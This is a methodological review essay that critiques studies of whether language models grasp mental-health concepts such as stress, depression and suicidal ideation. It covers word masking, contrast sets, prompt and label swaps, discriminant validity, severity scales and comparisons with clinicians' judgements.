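A score that stays stable when the wording changes is weak evidence that a model has internalised a concept, as a study of anxiety shows most clearly. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a logistic regression on posts from anxiety forums and general forums. This type of model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Utsa's used only 13 features: six sentiment scores, two counts of first-person pronouns, and five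 simple measures of form such as length and punctuation. Its F1 was 0.893, and fell only to 0.887 when Utsa masked words such as "anxiety", "panic" and "stressed", along with the names of medicines and forums, in both the training and the test posts.

Utsa takes the small drop after masking "anxiety" and "panic" as evidence that the model "learns genuine psychological patterns" and not vocabulary. But none of the 13 features counts either word. Masking them could only affect the classifier indirectly, for example through the sentiment scores, so a small drop was almost guaranteed. The two pronoun features alone gave an F1 of 0.870.

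The masked words were strong cues. They appear in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others, so labelling every post that contains one "anxious" would give a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.83. Disorder terms alone or pronouns alone can therefore predict most of these labels, so masking one still leaves the other available as a cue.

Suppose a classifier starts from even odds that a post shows anxiety and treats each cue as independent. The post's pronouns multiply those odds by 4, its length by 2, and the word "panic" by 100. The odds are then 800 to 1 with the word and 8 to 1 without it, so the classifier labels the post "anxious" either way. When other cues support the same label, a classifier can rely heavily on a word and still give the same answer after someone removes it.

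Pronouns may well carry real information about distress, since distressed people may write more about themselves. Utsa found that nine of twelve features, including both pronoun features, pointed the same way in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, though only three of the nine, all sentiment scores, were statistically significant there. But pronouns also separate personal stories from other kinds of post. One of the comparison forums was r/AskReddit, where people post questions for others to answer, and such questions rarely need an "I".

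How researchers mask the terms also matters. If they replace each disorder term with a placeholder, a classifier that counts placeholders can still detect which posts contained the terms. Utsa's features don't count placeholders, but a language model reading a post with three of them could easily guess what sort of word is missing.

### Meaning without the usual words

Using posts that convey distress without naming it would be more informative than deleting the words that name it. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write over 1,200 such messages. Each message combines an attitude to life and death (such as feeling detached from life), a distorted habit of thought (such as treating one setback as part of an endless pattern) and a source of stress (such as debt). For comparison, they used 309 posts from the suicide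 forum in SDCNL whose writers state their intentions plainly.

Eight models replied to the messages as if in a private conversation, and GPT-4 graded the replies. A reply counted as appropriate only if it met five conditions. It could not dismiss the person's feelings, deepen their distress, offer generic reassurance or encourage reliance on AI, and it had to urge them clearly to seek support from professionals or other people. These are the shares of appropriate replies for four of the models:

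| | Implicit | Implicit, model told of distress | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 49% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12% | 34% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 92% | 93% |

Llama and DeepSeek did far better on explicit messages than on implicit ones. The middle column shows the results when the prompt added that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult. This helped most with the implicit messages, so Li and colleagues argue that the models fail mainly because they miss the signs, rather than because they don't know how to respond.

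This is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't test labelling. A model that recognised suicidal ideation and replied warmly, but didn't mention outside help, would fail. GPT-3.5 probably did something like this, since it failed 69% of the time even when the writer had been explicit. The experiment also has no harmless messages, so a model that advised everyone to see a counsellor could do very well. The extra line in the prompt may just have made models more likely to give that advice. Adding the same line before a harmless message, such as a complaint about a broken dishwasher, would test this.

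The implicit and explicit sets also differ in more than explicitness, because GPT-4 wrote the implicit messages and Reddit users wrote the explicit ones. The implicit messages may not all express suicidal ideation. GPT-4 was told to imply it, but someone who is exhausted or grieving could also write about feeling detached from life. Two people with clinical backgrounds checked GPT-4's grades for 40 replies, but that does not show whether the messages express suicidal ideation.

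*Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested labelling on real tweets. It split 3,132 tweets, half of them labelled as depressed, by whether they contained "depression" or a related word. Such words appeared in 73% of the depressed tweets and 22% of the others. Five models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters then judged each tweet. The test wasn't zero-shot, since the prompt contained two worked examples. One of these used the word "depression" about somebody else, so the models had been shown that the word alone doesn't mean the writer is depressed.

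A program that looked only for those words would be right about 76% of the time. The models were right 78% to 87% of the time, so they must have used something else as well. But they wrongly answered "depressed" more often when a tweet mentioned depression, and missed depression more often when it didn't.

A sensible judge would also show the pattern that Shao and colleagues describe as a bias. About 77% of the tweets that mention depression are labelled depressed, compared with 26% of those that don't. Anyone who treats the word as one piece of evidence among several will therefore raise more false alarms when it is present and miss more cases when it is absent. To show that a model gives the word too much weight, researchers would have to add it to a tweet or remove it without changing what a reader can learn about the writer.

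Further training made one of these errors worse. Shao and colleagues tuned Llama, one of the five, on pairs of better and worse answers so that it would prefer the better ones. They then tested it on the 1,082 hardest tweets, for which every model had got at least one part of the analysis wrong:

| Tweets | Error | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention depression | False alarm | 56% | 42% |
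| Mention depression | Missed case | 10% | 8% |
| Don't mention it | False alarm | 32% | 6% |
| Don't mention it | Missed case | 33% | 51% |

The model's overall score for depression rose from 75.0% to 83.5%, but it now missed about half of the depressed writers who didn't use the word. Anyone who saw only the overall score would think the model had become better at recognising depression in general.

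### The usual words without the meaning

People write about distress for many reasons besides being distressed. They deny it, joke about it, quote a song, remember a bad year or worry about a friend. Turcan and McKeown's classifiers had trouble with Dreaddit posts about past episodes and other people's problems.

Newer systems still make such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues asked five psychiatrists to review 30 of DepressionAgent's cases, and they found that it had mistaken a general, educational remark about suicide risk for the speaker's own experience. It had also treated the lyrics of background music as the speaker's words, misread sarcasm and humour, and counted poor sleep caused by uncomfortable bedding as a lasting sleep problem. These examples don't show how common the errors are.

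Shao and colleagues did measure one of them. Their five models also had to decide whether each tweet described the writer's own state, and they were right 81% to 85% of the time. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right 87% of the time, because all of the depressed tweets and 73% of the others described the writer's own state. The models may still have been tracking who each tweet was about, but we can't tell from that score.

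Deliberate edits test this more directly. In *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) wrote 23 such tests for depression classifiers. They adapted them from CheckList, a method introduced by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020 for checking a language system one ability at a time, much as programmers test software. In some tests, they swapped "he" and "she", which shouldn't affect the answer. In 17 others, they added a sentence that reported or denied a symptom of depression and checked whether the classifier's confidence moved the wrong way.

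They tried the tests on BERT and two similar models after training them on labelled tweets or interviews. The pass mark was low. A classifier failed only if its confidence moved the wrong way by more than 0.1, so one that ignored the added sentence would have passed every time. These are the pass rates for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on pieces of the DAIC-WOZ interviews:

| Added sentence | Passed |
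|---|---|
| Denies problems with appetite | 99.99% |
| Denies problems with concentration | 99.97% |
| Denies suicidal thoughts, or says family are glad the writer is alive | 66.84% |

By that measure, in about a third of cases RoBERTa became more confident that a person was depressed after the person apparently denied being suicidal. It handled denials about appetite almost without error, so negation in general wasn't the problem. A likely explanation is that it reacted to the mention of self-harm even when the sentence denied it. The contrast was much weaker on one of the Twitter datasets, with pass rates of 75%, 72% and 66%.

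Novikova and Shkaruta changed "I" to "they", "he" or "she" only in posts labelled "not depressed". The right answer stays the same in those posts, so a classifier that always answers "not depressed" would pass. The most useful test would change the pronouns in the depressed posts, where the answer should change because the post would now describe someone else's depression. All of these results also come from models trained on labelled examples, so they don't show how a zero-shot model would behave.

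In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets for this purpose. An expert makes small edits to a test item, most of which change the right answer, and researchers check whether the model's answers change too. Here is a set for stress, with answers that follow the rule Dreaddit's annotators had to apply:

| Post | Is the writer stressed? |
|---|---|
| Rent is due on Friday and I can't cope. | Yes |
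| Rent is due on Friday and my sister can't cope. | No, the stress is hers |
| Rent is due on Friday and I can't complain. | No, the idiom means that things are fine |
| Rent is due on Friday and I can't stop checking my balance. | Yes, though no word names the feeling |

A program that reacts to the topic of rent would answer "yes" to all four and get two right. One that looks for "can't cope" would also get two right, the first and the third. One that looks for "I" would get three right, so it is better to score the set as a whole. A model that guesses at random gets all four right in one of 16 sets on average. If errors are independent, a model that is right about 70% of single posts gets all four right in $0.7^4$, or 24%, of sets, and one that is right about 90% does so in 66%.

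Further versions could put the stress in the past ("Last spring the rent was due and I couldn't cope") or quote someone else ("My flatmate says 'I can't cope' about everything"). A set for suicidal ideation could include the writer's own disclosure, a friend's worried message, a clear denial and someone who is "dying to see" a film. Jokes and exaggeration are realistic test cases because they were common in the teenagers' phone entries that Bloom and colleagues studied.

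The answers need checking before use, because a person who writes that their sister can't cope may well be worried, and someone who keeps checking their balance may just be waiting for their wages. Several people should label every version without knowing which ones are edits, and the researchers should drop any versions they disagree on. Current models would probably get all four of these short posts right. A harder set would make the same edits in posts as long as Dreaddit's, where a hundred other words still suggest the original answer.

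### Changing the question

An experimenter can also keep the post the same and change the prompt. A person who knows what stress is should give much the same answer to "Is the poster stressed?" and "Determine if the poster of this post is stressed". If a model's answers vary a lot between such wordings, the answers depend on something besides the post.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 on SDCNL with the plain prompt and 0.63 with added context that didn't explain what suicidal ideation is. If the higher score reflects knowledge of the concept, the model already had that knowledge but didn't use it with the plain prompt. The higher score is also hard to interpret, particularly when researchers try several prompts on the test posts and report the best result. The 0.63 came from one of three added contexts.

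The largest gain from a prompt comes from Esmi, Shahbahrami and colleagues (2025), in *Stress detection through prompt engineering with a general-purpose LLM*, the work with psychologists that Yi and colleagues cite. They first ran GPT-4 zero-shot on Dreaddit's training segments. Psychologists then examined the segments it had got wrong and explained why, and the researchers condensed the explanations into eight hints, which they added to the prompt. On the 715 test segments, the results were:

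| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 66.3% | 94.6% |
| With eight hints | 89.0% | 87.9% | 91.4% |

With the plain question, GPT-4 found nearly all the stressed writers but also labelled about half of the others as stressed. The hints cut that share to about 13%.

One possibility is that GPT-4 could already tell the two groups apart and the hints merely raised its threshold for answering "stressed". A calculation from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two things, suggests otherwise. Suppose that the model in effect gives each post a stress rating and answers "stressed" above some threshold, and that the ratings of stressed and unstressed posts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is

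$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ the same. For the plain question $d'$ is about 1.6, and with the hints it is about 2.5. With two classes of equal size, the best accuracy that any threshold can give is $\Phi(d'/2)$, which for the plain question is about 78.5%. So a better threshold could explain six or seven of the 17 points. The rest must come from telling the posts apart better, if the bell curves are roughly right.

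Esmi and colleagues also tried a prompt with five labelled examples and no hints. It reached 78.5%, about what the best threshold alone would give. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a few examples mainly show a model where to set the threshold.

Besides a better threshold, the hints could have conveyed part of the concept of stress or the habits of Dreaddit's annotators. The second is quite likely because of how Esmi and colleagues produced the hints. They showed psychologists only segments where GPT-4 disagreed with the label and asked them to explain GPT-4's mistake, so the psychologists had to take the label as correct. The labels are the majority votes of crowd workers, although Esmi and colleagues describe Dreaddit as labelled by psychologists.

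One of GPT-4's hints was to give more weight to the situation, such as a lost job, than to isolated emotional words. Dreaddit's workers had nearly the opposite instruction. If this hint helped, it may be because it described how the workers actually voted. But Esmi and colleagues report only the combined effect of all eight hints. Other hints may have been closer to the definition, and not relying on isolated emotional words is good advice for anyone trying to recognise stress.

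An earlier estimate put the highest possible accuracy on Dreaddit as low as 0.84, assuming that the labels of disputed segments are no better than chance. A model that reaches 0.89 on segments not used to write the hints suggests that the disputed labels follow some pattern. The pattern could be stress, which would mean that the labels are more accurate than the estimate assumed, or it could be a bias that the workers shared.

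Trying the same eight hints on another stress dataset, with different annotators, would help to show whether they convey the concept of stress or describe the habits of the workers who labelled Dreaddit. Most of the gain should carry over in the first case, and much less of it in the second. Esmi and colleagues repeated their test on five different splits, with an average accuracy of 88.5%, but all five came from Dreaddit.

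Those results were for the January 2025 version of GPT-4. The May version scored 87% without any hints and 90% with them. Esmi and colleagues conclude that it "has internalized many stress indicators previously provided externally". This is the same inference from zero-shot scores, except that the hints give some idea of what the model would have had to learn. By the calculation above, a gain of 15 points is too large to come from a change of threshold alone. But if the hints partly describe the habits of Dreaddit's annotators, a model that no longer needs them may have learned those habits, possibly from Dreaddit itself, which has been public since 2019.

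Prompts still matter a great deal with newer models. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a direct verdict on the video diaries, it found only 22.3% of the depression cases. In DepressionAgent, where it had to collect evidence and argue both sides first, the same model with the same training found 69.5%, and its precision stayed high.

### Swapping the label

The most radical change to a prompt is to replace its key word. A model might answer "Is the poster stressed?" by applying a definition of stress or by judging how well the word "stressed" fits the post. An experimenter can test which it does by giving the model a definition and changing the word it defines.

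In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models follow their instructions, using more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence implies another. Some prompts gave good instructions, and others were irrelevant or misleading. With a few dozen labelled examples to train on, models often learned as quickly from the bad instructions as from the good ones. Even instruction-tuned models often did well zero-shot with misleading prompts. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model used the instruction as a person would.

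Political scientists often classify texts with a codebook, which defines each category and what it excludes. Its definition of "protest" may differ from the everyday one. In 2024, Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith tested whether language models follow such definitions. Their checks included replacing the category names with meaningless labels and swapping the names between definitions. A model that relies on the names' usual meanings will not adjust its answers to fit the codebook. The open models they tested had difficulty following the definitions.

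The soup post, whose writer has exams, rent due and a calm evening, could serve for a similar test of stress. Three prompts would be enough:

- **The usual word and definition.** "Stressed" means that the writer expresses strain. The right answer is no.
- **A made-up word with the same definition.** "Blick" means that the writer expresses strain. The right answer is still no.
- **The usual word with a new definition.** "Stressed" means that the writer faces demanding circumstances, whatever the writer feels. The right answer is now yes.

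A model that does well only with the usual word probably relies on associations with that word. If it does well with all three, it can apply a definition, which is the third of the four senses of "internalised". It may not have known that definition before the prompt supplied it.

Failing the third prompt is harder to interpret. A model that keeps answering no might not be following its instructions, or its concept of stress might be so firm that a contradictory definition doesn't override it. A psychiatrist might likewise keep using "depressed" in its usual sense on a form that defined it as "unemployed". The made-up word avoids this problem because there is no existing concept of "blick" for the definition to contradict.

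## Does the model draw the concept's boundaries where clinicians do?

A model might apply a made-up definition perfectly but still classify anyone who sounds unhappy as stressed when a prompt asks only whether the writer is stressed. It could do well on Dreaddit because many unhappy writers are stressed. But it would also classify grieving, lonely or depressed writers as stressed, so its concept would be something broader, such as distress.

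Such a model would lack discriminant validity, a problem psychologists first encountered with questionnaires. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting it by measuring several traits, each by several methods. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire should correlate more strongly with a psychiatrist's ratings of anxiety than with scores on an anger questionnaire. If the two questionnaires correlate more strongly with each other, they may mostly measure something they share, such as how people fill in questionnaires.

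A zero-shot prompt is a method in this sense. If a model's answers about stress match its answers about depression more closely than they match people's judgements of stress, the model is probably answering the same broader question in both cases.

### Two questions about the same post

Dreaddit and DepSeverity allow a direct test, because they label the same posts, one for stress and the other for depression. An experimenter would match the posts by their text, ask the model about stress and depression in separate prompts, and sort the answers by the posts' two labels. Each cell here holds an invented example:

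| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed | "I'm behind on everything, and I no longer see the point." | "My thesis is due on Monday, and I can't sleep." |
| Not stressed | "Nothing's gone wrong. I just haven't enjoyed anything since March." | "My thesis is in, and I'm off to the beach." |

The first and last examples can't test whether the model distinguishes the concepts, since a model that detects only distress would get both questions right on each. The worried thesis writer and the person who enjoys nothing are more useful because the right answers to the two questions differ in those cases, so a model that always gives the same answer to both must get one wrong.

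Jia and colleagues report one score for stress and another for depression, which is not enough to fill in the table. The best small model they tested, Phi-3.5-mini, has a macro-F1 of 0.70 on stress and 0.68 on depression. A model that never distinguished the two could score higher. Suppose that 52% of posts are stressed, 27% are depressed and every depressed post is also stressed. Suppose too that the model always gives the same answer to both questions, and that it answers yes for 95% of the posts that are both, 50% of those that are only stressed and 25% of those that are neither. Its macro-F1 would be 0.74 on stress and 0.73 on depression.

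The share of posts that are stressed but not depressed is at least the difference between the two overall shares:

$$P(\text{stressed, not depressed}) \;\geq\; P(\text{stressed}) - P(\text{depressed}) = 0.52 - 0.27 = 0.25$$

A zero-shot model doesn't need posts set aside for training, so the test could use all of the roughly 3,550 posts. Nearly 900 of them must be like the worried thesis writer's. The overall share of each label doesn't determine how many posts are labelled depressed but not stressed, and there could be none.

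That would be a problem, because a model can get the thesis posts right without having two concepts. It might place every post on a single scale of distress and require more distress to answer "depressed" than to answer "stressed". A mildly distressed post would then get the right pair of answers. But for the person who enjoys nothing, such a model would tend to answer "stressed" more readily than "depressed", which is the wrong way round. Only a model that gave the right pair of answers more often than the reversed pair in both cells would have to be tracking at least two things. Those two things might still be words about deadlines and words about emptiness, so the contrast sets described earlier would still be needed afterwards.

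The two sets of labels also came from different people. A post may be labelled stressed but not depressed only because Dreaddit's crowd workers set a lower threshold than DepSeverity's two annotators. It would help if a few people relabelled the posts in those two cells for both stress and depression.

### Suicidal language or general distress?

Before their main test on teenagers' phone entries, Bloom and colleagues tried zero-shot prompts with GPT-4o mini on several examples. They dropped these prompts because they did not clearly separate suicide-related language from signs of wider troubles such as depression and anxiety. They give no scores for this trial, so it is only an informal observation. In the main test, the model still raised many false alarms, even though the prompt included a shortened version of the human coders' manual and eight labelled examples.

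They also gave the model the narrower task of picking out entries that expressed the writer's own current and sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It read the 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged, along with others typed at about the same time. Its recall was 0.65 and its precision 0.34. One difficulty was a slang abbreviation for killing oneself, which teenagers used both seriously and to complain about minor problems such as missing a bus.

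By the human coders' count, only about 8% of the flagged entries fitted the description, so GPT-4o mini's precision of 0.34 was about four times what random selection would achieve. The link with the teenagers' histories was also stronger for the entries it selected. In one group, the odds that an entry was flagged were 1.33 times as high for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as for those without. The odds that an entry was both flagged and selected by the model were 2.70 times as high. The model evidently captured part of the distinction but drew the boundary too widely.

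General distress is a less useful clue when everyone in the test is a psychiatric patient. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 1,064 patients at a hospital in Seoul who had completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families and other people. The labels came from questionnaires the patients filled in, so nobody inferred them from the text. GPT-4o was given what each patient had written about themselves and output 1 or 0. Its AUROC was 0.72 for depression and, among the 882 patients with the relevant questionnaire, 0.73 for high suicide risk. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, and it equals balanced accuracy when a model outputs only 1 or 0.

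Lho and colleagues acknowledge that the models may detect general psychological distress instead of specific conditions. Their figures allow a rough check. On a depression questionnaire, the patients at high risk of suicide averaged 75.7 and the others 62.0, with standard deviations of 9.6 and 11.7. The gap between the groups is therefore about 1.28 standard deviations. If both follow a bell curve, the best single cut-off on the depression score would identify the high-risk patients with a balanced accuracy of

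$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28}{2}\right) \approx 0.74$$

Someone who knew how depressed each patient was, but nothing about their suicidal thoughts, would thus do about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o, though, had only the sentences and not the questionnaire scores. Doing about as well with less information may mean that it detected something specific to suicide risk. Comparing patients who were equally depressed but differed in suicide risk would show whether it did.

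### Telling one disorder from another

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, scored 0.97 or 0.98 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1 when asked zero-shot whether the writers of about 101,000 posts were depressed. Half of the posts came from mental health datasets. The other half came from two general collections of Reddit stories, one in which people ask whether they behaved badly and another in which they confess to mishaps. A model could therefore score well without drawing the boundaries of depression accurately, just by recognising whether a post is about mental health.

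Because of how the posts were labelled, the model may even have scored higher by ignoring the boundaries of depression. Each half of the test contains exactly 50,480 posts, a total the mental health half reaches only by including every post in its five datasets. About 4,700 of those posts carry other labels, mostly anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). If they all counted as "depression", as the matching totals suggest, GPT-5.5 can have made only about 3,100 errors in the whole test, so it must have answered "depression" for at least a third of the 4,700. Some of these writers may well have been depressed too, since many people have depression alongside anxiety or PTSD, but a model that distinguished carefully between the conditions would have scored lower.

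GPT-5.5 did much better at telling disorders apart when the prompt listed them. With depression, anxiety and PTSD as the options, its accuracy and F1 scores ranged from about 0.83 to 0.90, above most of the trained classifiers. Most of the methods tended to confuse depression with anxiety. Writers on mental health forums often name their disorder, which would make the choice easier. Even so, the improvement suggests that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to find a model's boundaries, because asking only about depression encourages a yes for anything close to it, while a list makes the model compare disorders.

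Clinical records show the same generosity over a much wider range of concepts. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, tested 11 open models on 358 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. For each of 109 concepts, from guilt and hopelessness to delusions and suicidal ideation, a separate prompt asked whether the note mentioned it. Two clinicians had marked the right answers. These are averages over the concepts for the weakest and strongest zero-shot models, and for the strongest after further help:

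| | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8B, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-small, zero-shot | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-small, up to five example phrases | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-small, trained on annotated notes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Aya-8B found nearly every concept mentioned in the notes, but on average about seven of every eight of its yes answers were wrong. An older program that looks for set expressions scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered, well above every zero-shot model. The task suits such a program, because clinicians write in standard terms and a mention counted even if the note denied the symptom. But counting denied symptoms can't explain the false alarms, because a model that ignored those mentions would lose recall, not precision.

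Some of the largest gains from training were on terms such as "hypothymia", a clinical word for low mood. The clinicians had marked this concept almost only where a note used the word itself or something very close. An untrained model that marked every description of low mood as hypothymia would have been wrong by this convention, but that would hardly show that it had failed to learn the word's meaning. Frydman-Gani and colleagues also ran older models in compressed form on Spanish text, which made up little of the training data for at least some of them. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to guess the convention.

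A model can also draw a concept's boundaries too narrowly. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the life stories of seven Polish speakers, transcribed from interviews of about an hour. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Each model diagnosed each person three times, without a list of options, and six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists did so once.

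| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline: recall | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Borderline: precision | 72.7% | 100% |
| Borderline: F1 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Narcissistic: recall | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| Narcissistic: F1 | 6.7 | 50.0 |

Twelve of the 16 models got exactly 12 of their 21 diagnoses right. A model would get this score if it recognised every borderline patient and the healthy volunteer but missed every narcissistic patient. The score is also slightly above the clinicians' average, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that most models diagnosed personality disorders as well as experienced professionals.

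The models did identify the narcissistic patients as unwell, and they rated the severity of their condition correctly 41% of the time, against 22% for the clinicians. Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoid "narcissism" because it sounds like an insult. If so, the models may have the concept but not use the word, and a made-up label with the same definition would be a good way to test this. There were only three narcissistic patients, so the failure may also be partly due to their particular stories.

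### From whether to how much

Clinicians also need to place people within a category, where every model that Jia and colleagues tested scored much lower. Rescaling the scores removes the part of the fall that comes from having fewer lucky guesses. If $s$ is the score and $c$ is the score expected by chance, then

$$r = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. With their own baselines as $c$ (0.50 for two classes, 0.25 for four and 0.20 for five), the macro-F1 scores become:

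| | Yes-or-no tasks, mean | Depression, four levels | Suicide risk, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Five small models, mean | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

GPT-4 loses almost half of its lead over chance, and the small models lose more than half, so having more classes does not fully explain the fall. The baselines are the macro-F1 scores from guessing at random while using each label as often as it occurs. If chance is instead defined as the lower score from always giving the same answer, all six figures rise, but the fall remains.

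Even after rescaling, a model can correctly label a post "mild" only by placing it above one boundary and below the next. If it rates a quarter of mild posts too high and a quarter too low, it labels only half of them correctly, even though it places 75% of them on the correct side of each boundary. Macro-F1 also penalises a near miss as much as confusing minimal with severe depression.

Models seem to do much better when the prompt spells out the levels. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, collected about 1,200 short posts from Reddit's forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Psychologists and trained assessors rated each post from 0 (no ideation) to 6 (suicidal behaviour). The prompt gave the models no labelled examples, but it listed the scale's six screening questions and asked for an answer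 to each. Claude 3 Sonnet and o3-mini each matched the human label on 73% of posts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the weakest of the five models, matched it on 60%. A conventional classifier trained on labelled posts matched it on 56%.

This is fairly good evidence of an ability to apply the scale's definitions, though not of knowing them beforehand, since seven levels leave little room for luck and the trained classifier did worse. Patil and colleagues report that most errors fell between neighbouring levels, such as active thoughts with and without some intent. But dividing Claude's average error over all posts by its share of wrong answers shows that it was off by 1.7 levels on average when it was wrong, so some of its errors must have been much larger. Mistral and Gemini also tended to find early suicidal ideation in posts that had none, apparently reacting to strong emotion. (The paper describes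 its metrics as measures of "translation quality", evidently a leftover from other work, so the figures may deserve some caution.)

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) found errors in the opposite direction. The model Mixtral-8x7B looked for 16 risk factors, including hopelessness, a suicide plan and previous attempts, in 100 conversations from a German crisis text service for young people. A weighted total placed each conversation at one of four risk levels. Four counsellors trained in psychology had rated the conversations in the same way. Zero-shot, the model recognised 93% of the low-risk cases but only 5% of the high-risk and 6% of the very-high-risk ones. Worked examples raised the last two figures to 48% and 31%.

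Its balanced accuracy for the high-risk level was 0.49, no better than chance. Yet the paper's agreement statistic for that level was 0.67, the highest for any of the three kinds of prompt, so that statistic is a poor measure of performance here.

Part of the failure may come from the set-up. The conversations often ran to hundreds of messages, and for each question Mixtral saw only the five extracts that a search program ranked most relevant. But missing extracts can't explain its reasoning. When Thomas and colleagues had Mixtral reason step by step, its output in one case stated that the patient had confirmed having a plan for suicide, then concluded that there was no explicit suicidal ideation. Anyone who grasps the two concepts knows that a person with a plan has been thinking about suicide. Mixtral failed to draw that inference, and a yes-or-no score alone would not have shown this.

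Mixtral dates from 2023, and most of the other models compared with clinicians are also old, but newer models still have difficulty with severity. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had macro-F1 scores of only 0.34 and 0.36 on four levels of suicide severity, after the same rescaling. Kim and colleagues tested depression severity on posts split almost equally among four levels. Their best trained classifier was right on 58% of posts, and the zero-shot approach did significantly worse, but they don't specify whether the zero-shot result came from GPT-5.5 or the older GPT-4o.

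### Knowing what the judgement is for

Clinicians classify people to decide what to do, and the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) comes close to testing that decision. It consists of 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each with two possible replies from a helper. The test-taker rates every reply from –3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between these ratings and the average ratings of a panel of experts on suicide, so lower is better.

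McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave the original instructions to three models and compared the results with published scores for people:

| | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Experts' own reference score | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| Master's-level counsellors, after training | 41.0 |
| Doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
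| GPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| Master's-level counsellors, before training | 54.7 |
| Psychiatrists (Italy) | 55.7 |
| General practitioners (Italy) | 91.1 |

All three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did. GPT-4o's score works out to a distance of 0.95 points per reply from the experts' ratings. On average it was 0.87 points too favourable, so nearly all of that distance came from overrating. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.93, so it distinguished better replies from worse ones fairly well but set the standard too low. Claude's pattern was similar, with a smaller bias and a correlation of 0.96.

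Rating replies well is stronger evidence of clinical knowledge than labelling stress correctly, because a good rating depends on how the reply would affect the patient. But McBain and colleagues point out that judging a reply is easier than writing one. The inventory has also been in print since 1997, so parts of it may have been in the models' training data.

### When clinicians disagree

One objection to all these comparisons is that clinicians also disagree with one another. If they don't share a boundary, failing to match it is hardly a flaw in the model.

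The best support for the claim that models draw the boundaries where clinicians do comes from *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025). Five clinicians read 125 invented journal entries and rated the suicide risk as none, low, moderate or high. They gave the same rating 56% of the time (kappa = 0.54). The combined rating from five GPT models matched the clinicians' consensus on 66% of entries, compared with 30% expected by chance. On the simpler question of whether to intervene (moderate or high risk) or not (none or low), it matched the consensus on 92%.

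The models also tended to go wrong where the clinicians were unsure. On the entries they rated with most confidence, the clinicians agreed with one another perfectly, and the combined model matched all their decisions on whether to intervene. On the entries they rated with least confidence, their kappa was only 0.12, and the model matched 83% of the decisions.

Most of the team worked for NeuroFlow, a company that sells a digital mental health platform. GPT-4o mini wrote the entries, which may be easier for GPT models to judge than what patients write. A consensus is steadier than any one person's opinion, so 66% agreement with a consensus isn't necessarily better than 56% agreement between individuals. A fairer test would compare the model and each clinician in turn with the consensus of the remaining clinicians.

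Agreement among human judges varies enormously with the question. The coefficients below come from different formulas, but all of them correct for luck, as the kappa for Dreaddit does:

| Judgement | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this phone entry about suicide? (Bloom and colleagues) | Trained coders | 0.82 |
| Columbia scale level of a post (Patil and colleagues) | Psychologists and trained assessors | 0.82 |
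| Risk level of a crisis chat (Thomas and colleagues) | Four counsellors | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Risk level of a journal entry (Holley and colleagues) | Five clinicians | 0.54 |
| Which personality disorder, if any? (Drożdż and colleagues) | Six clinicians | 0.11 |

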